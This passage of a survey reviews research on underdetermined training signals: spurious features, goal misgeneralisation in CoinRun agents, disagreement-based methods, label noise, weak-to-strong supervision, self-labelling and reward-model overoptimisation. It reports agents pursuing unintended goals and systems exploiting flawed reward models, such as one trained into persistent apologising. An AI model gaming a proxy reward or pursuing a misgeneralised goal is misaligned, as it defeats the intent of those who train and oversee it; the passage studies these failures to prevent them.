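The labels underdetermine the rule, because a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit them. The labellers knew that "dog" meant the animal, but they didn't write that down. Testing on held-back photographs doesn't help, because they show the same sofas and grass, so both rules score 100%. The background is a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in the training data but not in general. Which rule the network learns depends on its design and training procedure, and both tend to favour the rule that is easier to learn.

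### Snow, wolves and random seeds

Armstrong's example of a classifier that detects snow instead of wolves matches an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* They trained a simple classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers made a bad classifier on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

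In a test of whether people would notice that a classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its answers. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

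The best evidence for underdetermination that nobody deliberately created comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary ImageNet pictures the copies performed nearly identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

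The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures. For 113 ImageNet classes, two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary pictures and on 50.9% of pictures from ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings. For a larger network pretrained on some 300 million pictures, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

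These differences explain only a small part of the accuracy that models lose under shift. On pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell by 56 points, while the 50 copies mostly differed from each other by only a few points. Picking the best seed would therefore recover little of the loss.

In some cases a model scores higher on the training data by using the wrong feature, which is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the image, so a model that uses it is more accurate on the training distribution. Searching among equally accurate models won't find one that ignores the ink, because models that ignore it score lower.

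### The agent that ran past the coin

Underdetermination also affects systems that learn from rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids monsters and pits, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

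An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues' *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Even within one agent, the same rewards produced two different wrong rules. The actor, which chooses the moves, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, yet the actor walked through the wall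 all 114 times that it got there.

Sometimes there is no right rule until someone chooses one. In a maze experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A person who had seen only the training mazes couldn't have said whether the agent was meant to follow colour or shape.

Adding training examples on which the rules give different results is an effective remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. So the training data had to show that the coin's position could vary, but didn't have to cover every position.

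Such examples may be too rare to have an effect if developers leave them to chance. Suppose a mouse in a maze scores 1 for finding cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may never correct it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to train against the worst case instead. They use regret, the difference between the best achievable score on a level $\theta$ and the score of the agent's policy $\pi$:

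$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. For the mouse that goes to the corner, regret is 0 in most mazes and 1 in the 1% where going to the corner is wrong, so the adversary supplies more of those mazes. An agent within 0.01 of the optimum on this objective is provably within 0.01 of the best possible average on any mix of levels in the simulator. In experiments with simple grid worlds, current versions of the method misgeneralised less than standard training, but still did so at times. The method needs a simulator that can produce levels where the wrong rule fails and a reward that is correct in them, so people must still decide in advance what counts as success there.

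### Why confidence need not fall

If the pet classifier learned only the background rule, it can label a dog on a sofa "cat" with high confidence, because the sofa is clearly visible and the rule needs nothing else. The two rules conflict on this image, but the network would be uncertain only if it had also learned the second rule, or at least detected the features that rule depends on.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers decline the cases in which they were least confident, and measured their accuracy on the rest. They used five datasets with known spurious features, and average accuracy rose on all five. On photographs of faces, where the task was to name the hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, accuracy fell for the combination of hair colour and gender that the classifier handled worst. In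 that group, the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. On three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth dataset, made up of pairs of sentences, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst.

One of the mixed results came from chest X-rays, where the task was to find fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a tube, and classifiers can learn to look for the tube. They then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis. Referring low-confidence cases to a doctor may miss these patients. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that evens out accuracy between groups, declining cases helped every group, but that method requires a group label for each training example.

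This problem also affects OOD detectors. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) studies classifiers that separate water birds from land birds partly by the background. Pictures with a familiar background but neither kind of bird are hard to flag as unfamiliar. Detection got much worse as the background became more strongly linked to the label in the training data, even for unfamiliar pictures without that background.

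*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) let a CoinRun agent call on a better-trained one when it was uncertain which move to make, and tested five measures of that uncertainty. The agent rarely called for help when it came to the misplaced coin. It mostly called at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. An anomaly detector that used the agent's internal features did better, but only about as well as calling for help at random moments.

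To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real system couldn't do in advance. The helper that received the screen image called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received only the agent's internal features called for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and it seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect and comes from one small agent, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding about the network whose training never required it to tell cats from dogs.

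A 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues is a little more favourable to confidence. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports that a threshold on the probability of the agent's preferred move was one of the two best methods, while an ensemble and the anomaly detectors didn't beat random requests. The other best method called for help with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have called for help the longer a level lasted. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, and that help would come too late if the mistaken goal were dangerous.

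### Training predictors to disagree

If a network has learned only one rule, an engineer can make it learn another. The engineer needs unlabelled examples of the new situation, such as photographs from the owner's new flat, where both animals use the sofa. The engineer then trains several predictors that all fit the labels but give different answers on the unlabelled photographs. Where their answers differ, the labels don't determine which is right, and a person can decide.

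Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned this idea into a method called DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, usually two. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the labelled photographs, so every head has to fit the labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, such as half cats and half dogs, so that a head can't keep the second term low by always answering "cat". $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms.

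Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could base its answers on the background and reverse them on every new photograph. Suppose the 100 unlabelled photographs contain 25 of each combination of animal and background.

| Pair of heads | Both "cat" | "cat", "dog" | "dog", "cat" | Both "dog" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and background | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
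| Background and its reverse | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Background and animal | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |

Only the last pair is independent, so training favours it. DivDis then ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the top few (16 in most of the experiments), and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a dog on a sofa would be enough to decide between the two rules here. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything new, by looking at which part of a training picture each head relies on.

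Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a hard version of the bird task, in which every training picture showed a water bird on water or a land bird on land. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis got 82.4% right. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8%, or 36.0% when a person's labels were used to choose the better network. Evidently, different random seeds had not produced a network that relied on the bird rather than the background. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, and the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides reached 86.7%. DivDis did less well on faces, with 55.0% on the worst group. An earlier method reached 81.1% on that measure when researchers tuned it with group labels, and 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

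The result depends heavily on which unlabelled examples the engineer has. Suppose 90 of the 100 photographs show cats on sofas and dogs on grass. The animal rule and the background rule then agree on 90 of them and share 0.53 bits of information, so some other rule that is more independent of the background than the animal rule gets a lower loss. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this dependence in experiments. DivDis worked best when the spurious rule was right on half of the unlabelled examples. D-BAT, a rival method that pushes the second predictor to disagree with the first on every unlabelled example, worked best when the spurious rule was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the proportion was different, and no method of this kind can work if the spurious rule is right on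 every unlabelled example.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best choice of network and pretraining could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that training more than two predictors did not meaningfully improve it. They assumed that somebody always picks the best predictor afterwards, so any mistake in that choice would add to these losses.

### Concept extrapolation in practice

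Armstrong's concept extrapolation applies the same strategy to goals. In an interview for AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When the word and the expression don't match, the system should work out several things its reward could have meant.

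He also explains why the unlabelled examples matter so much. In one example, the labelled pictures show the same handwritten digit twice, one above the other, with the label "zero" or "one". People notice two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of rules fit. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, and that this is the difference worth asking about. If those pictures had mismatched left and right halves instead, there would be a different question to ask.

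Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with ACE, a proprietary algorithm. The agent first trained as usual, with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and recorded the screen for the first 50 steps. ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical picture for each goal and chose the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward.

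| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The version that pursued both goals beat the standard agent without human help in the new levels, so it repaired part of the error by itself. This worked because an agent can collect the coin and then carry on to the end. Pursuing both goals would not help when they conflict, as with the red line and the yellow gem. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the ACE agents had practice on the new levels that the standard agent didn't get. Since the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers can't readily check how it found exactly the two goals that mattered.

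These methods differ most in what someone has to provide.

| Method | From the new situation | From people |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Unlabelled examples in which the features come apart | Usually 16 labels on disputed examples |
| ACE, one choice | Recordings of 50 levels, then practice in them | A choice between two pictures |
| ACE, both goals | The same | Nothing further |
| Minimax regret | A simulator that can generate the telling levels | A correct reward for them, in advance |

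Each method needs access to the new situation before the system has to perform well in it. The pet owner can let the camera run for a week and then answer a few questions, but a driverless car that meets something strange at speed has one example and no time to train a second predictor. Where a pool of examples does exist, the system can find the ambiguity itself and needs very little human input, so it depends on people much less than the argument against self-correction implies.

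### Are labels the cause?

The coin agent learned the wrong goal without human labels, since the game awarded the points. This suggests that the problem comes from what the training examples have in common, regardless of who or what scores them. CLIP, which learns from captions instead of class labels, is a larger test. ImageNet classifiers typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while the original CLIP models lost about 6.

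Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to explain the difference. They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models with the same score on the ordinary test would have on the shifted one. If those models fall from 75% to 63% and a new model falls from 75% to 69%, the new model's effective robustness is 6 points.

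To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same pictures with class labels. Neither network was nearly as robust as the original CLIP. Both followed the same trend under distribution shift, so replacing labels with captions made no difference to robustness.

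They then removed most of the language but kept the varied pictures, pretraining a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions. They fine-tuned it on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as an ordinary label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. These scores are low for large models, and the class names still came from text that people wrote. But the two experiments together are good evidence that CLIP owes its robustness to varied pictures. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them consistently.

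The more recent DINOv3 fits this explanation. It learns its representations without text or labels, yet it loses only slightly more accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test than the original CLIP models did.

Varied data may help simply because they contain pictures like those in the test. A sketch of a dog is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but not for one trained on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the closest matches to the test pictures from a large web collection, until the remaining pictures were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures did worse on some tests but still performed well overall. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and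 colleagues removed whole styles instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that examples of the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

The two results are compatible, because deleting the nearest matches to a test sketch leaves plenty of other sketches in the collection. CLIP can evidently generalise well beyond near-copies of its training images, but it depends much more on having seen the same general kind of picture. This supports a moderate form of the first premise, in which "situations like the labelled ones" includes a wide range of situations but not all of them.

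Labels can still reduce robustness when developers use them to adapt a pretrained model. Andreassen and others (2021), cited by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared adjusting the whole network with freezing it and training only a new last layer on the same labels. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, adjusting the whole network gave about 2% higher accuracy on familiar data and 7% lower accuracy on shifted data.

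"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" attributes fine-tuning's poorer results on shifted data to the new last layer, which starts out random, so the early corrections change the network's features to suit it. Training changes the features that the training pictures use but not those that only unfamiliar pictures would use, and the last layer ends up suited to the changed features. Training the last layer first and then the whole network largely avoids this. In the experiments, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted data. The labels were the same throughout, so the damage came from how much of the network training was allowed to change.

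## Errors in human labels and models that surpass their labellers

The labels on the sofa and grass photographs were all correct, but two rules fitted them. Many human labels are wrong. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so whether a model can be more accurate than the people who wrote them depends on the kind of mistakes they made.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose tired labellers write the wrong class on a random 20% of the pet photographs. In a large group of similar pictures, such as ginger cats in daylight, about 80% of the labels are "cat" and 20% are "dog". Nothing in the pictures predicts which labels are wrong, so the network gets the lowest average loss by giving each picture an 80% probability of "cat". Its top answer is then "cat" every time, so it is right on all of these photographs even though only about 80% of their labels are correct.

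Now suppose the labellers are careful but believe that hairless cats are dogs, and that hairless cats make up 5% of the photographs. They label every hairless cat "dog", so their labels are 95% accurate. The network learns this error as it would learn any other regularity, so it gets at most 95% right, and more labels from the same people wouldn't help. The less accurate labels in the earlier case therefore produce a better model.

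A model can tolerate more random label noise when there are more classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers mistakes spread evenly across the wrong classes. With unlimited data, suitable networks still reach the best possible accuracy if the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 90%, because at that noise level the right label is only as common as each wrong one.

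In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The network still classified over 90% of test digits correctly. A hundred random labels include about ten of each digit, so the correct label was only slightly more common than each wrong one, by about 11 to 10. Training on such noisy labels requires a larger dataset.

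### Mistakes in standard test sets

Real labelling mistakes are mostly systematic, according to Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They searched for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

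On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings, and was 5.8% for ImageNet. Experts then checked a sample of ImageNet pictures that the algorithm hadn't flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, which would put the total near 20%. In over half of these cases, the picture showed two valid classes.

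A model trained on imperfect labels can help find errors in them. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged ImageNet labels, 2.6 times the rate among the others. A person still had to decide which of the flagged labels were wrong.

Larger models also reproduced more of the mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the test pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The small ResNet-18 rose from last to first with the corrected labels. NASNet couldn't have memorised the wrong labels in training, because these pictures were in the test set. It may have learned the pattern of the labellers' mistakes from other pictures, or its developers may have favoured designs that scored well on this test set. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

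Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking on the full test set, because the corrected pictures made up only 2.9% of those with an agreed label. If the proportion rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

### Training on the spread of opinion

When labellers disagree about a blurred picture, the minority's answers may reflect what else the picture resembles rather than carelessness. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, about 51 per picture, and called the result CIFAR-10H. If 30 of 50 people choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog", the training target becomes 60% cat and 40% dog instead of 100% cat.

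The researchers trained eight network designs on these targets and, for comparison, on single labels for the same pictures. They then tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. The least familiar set replaced the original animals with relatives, such as gazelles in place of deer and zebras in place of horses.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, spread of opinion | Loss, single labels | Loss, spread of opinion |
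|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Furthest set | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Both gains were larger under the greater shift. Loss improved partly because the networks trained on the spread of opinion were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Still, a network that gets half of the furthest pictures wrong is far from robust. The experiment also compared the two kinds of target on the same pictures, even though measuring the spread of opinion took fifty people per picture. Those fifty people could instead have labelled fifty different pictures, which might have helped more.

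### When a network memorises the mistakes

Random mistakes average out only if the network doesn't fit each one individually. Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. To label one ginger cat "dog", the network has to use some detail that distinguishes that photograph from those of other ginger cats, such as the pattern on a cushion. A few hundred such exceptions may do little harm on similar photographs, where the cushions rarely matter. But photographs taken in another house may have different cushions, lighting and camera all at once, which can change many of the network's answers.

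Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, tested this on satellite pictures in which the region was a spurious feature. They corrupted each training label with 50% probability and trained more than 400 models in different ways. Among models that fitted every label, including the corrupted ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar pictures had lower accuracy on shifted ones. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together, which is the usual accuracy-on-the-line pattern. They also rose together, though less closely, among models that didn't fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

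More data made the problem worse in a simple linear model. Accuracy on familiar data improved, but the larger dataset also contained more wrong labels to memorise, and accuracy under shift fell. The noise in the satellite experiment was far heavier than the error rates in standard test sets, and in a test with coloured digits, low levels of noise did not disrupt the usual relationship. A developer with very noisy labels could choose the model with the best ordinary test score and end up with one of the least accurate under shift.

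### Weak supervisors and strong students

A model can also surpass labels whose errors are not random, if it has already learned more about the task than the labeller knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

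First, they trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

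In one test on ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a classifier on top of DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 42%. A PGR of 0% would mean that the student was no better than its supervisor.

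The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% for small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size improved results, especially for large students |
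| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No method recovered most of the gap |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, so a model can be better than its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already has a good representation of the task from pretraining, and the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The poor result on preferences matters because reward models are trained to predict preferences.

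The student can also learn to imitate its supervisor. When the gap between the two was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes, even before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that point required correct labels.

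Further experiments varied the type of mistake while keeping the number the same. In one, the supervisor used only a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly and ended up little more accurate than the supervisor. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. The tired labellers made random mistakes like these, whereas the ones who believed that hairless cats were dogs made consistent mistakes that a student could learn.

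Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to copy, because language models learn from so much human text that they could become very good at predicting what a person would say. The same text contains many correct human answers, which may have made the students' knowledge unusually easy to bring out. The DINO result avoids this second problem because that model was pretrained without class labels or captions.

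Theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error in terms of the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and advises against training the student too long on the supervisor's labels.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In those experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learned from. But a radiologist used to one type of scanner may have to label images from another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training a weak supervisor on ordinary ImageNet pictures and having it label corrupted ones for a stronger student. The student ended up less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

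The proposed remedy, RAVEN, trains a student model on the answers of several weak supervisors that differ in their random seeds. The supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it matters which ones the student learns from. The student first learns only from examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then learns from the rest, while training also adjusts the weight given to each supervisor's answers. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the greatest weight, even though the method had no correct labels to identify it. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN did at least 30% better than the alternatives. If all the supervisors made the same mistake, the student would still learn it, because training starts with the answers they agree on.

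### Labels from the model itself

If a pretrained model already knows the answers, developers might do without the supervisor altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which a model labels its own training data. It searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

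The first term, weighted by $\alpha$, is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from its input $x_i$ and all the other labelled examples. The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, the search could end up giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that it doesn't get stuck after an early mistake. Later steps can revise earlier labels.

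Training on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for training on the benchmark's own answers. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from crowd workers. The method also correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

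The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they may not reflect faults that reward models share.

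ICM can bring out only concepts that are prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions didn't reveal this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. This supports Armstrong's view that coherence and observation aren't enough to determine what people want, at least when their preference is unusual. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such methods work because coherent labels are those the pretrained model can describe briefly, and a preference for short descriptions guards against overfitting.

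Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later found, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, that the original tests were too easy. They tried much simpler methods on the same datasets, and showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. When they used over ten times as much training data, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, while the label-free methods they tested mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished.

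In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests. They included a method related to ICM that uses less compute and feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples, but they didn't run ICM itself. In one test, the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true. Almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another, a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 points.

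The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no factual answer, as on mathematics. When nearly all the training examples were safe computer commands, the methods that learned from them were poor at recognising malicious ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Even a few labels from an unrelated task can therefore be better than none. Canavan and colleagues point out that label-free methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, but that without such labels nobody would notice if the methods failed.

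### Optimising against a reward model

Training a system to score highly with a reward model changes the system's answers, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those that people compared. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The system trained against it apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

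*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of failure develops. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure true quality.

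The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system writes $n$ answers and outputs the one with the highest proxy score. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the system's parameters. To measure how far either method has moved the outputs, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new system's answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$, where $\pi$ is an answer's probability now and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ its probability before optimisation. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in true quality followed

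$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and the gain there is 1. Choosing from about 22,000 answers gives $d = 3$ and a gain of only 0.75, although the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

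Even random errors in the scores do not average out here, because the search tends to select answers whose errors raise their score. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average. True quality would still rise with the score, but half as fast. The observed fall in true quality must therefore have another cause, such as errors that grow as answers become less like the ones people compared.

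More preference data and larger reward models reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. The problem also persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits results from methods that train a system directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

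### Ensembles and more comparisons

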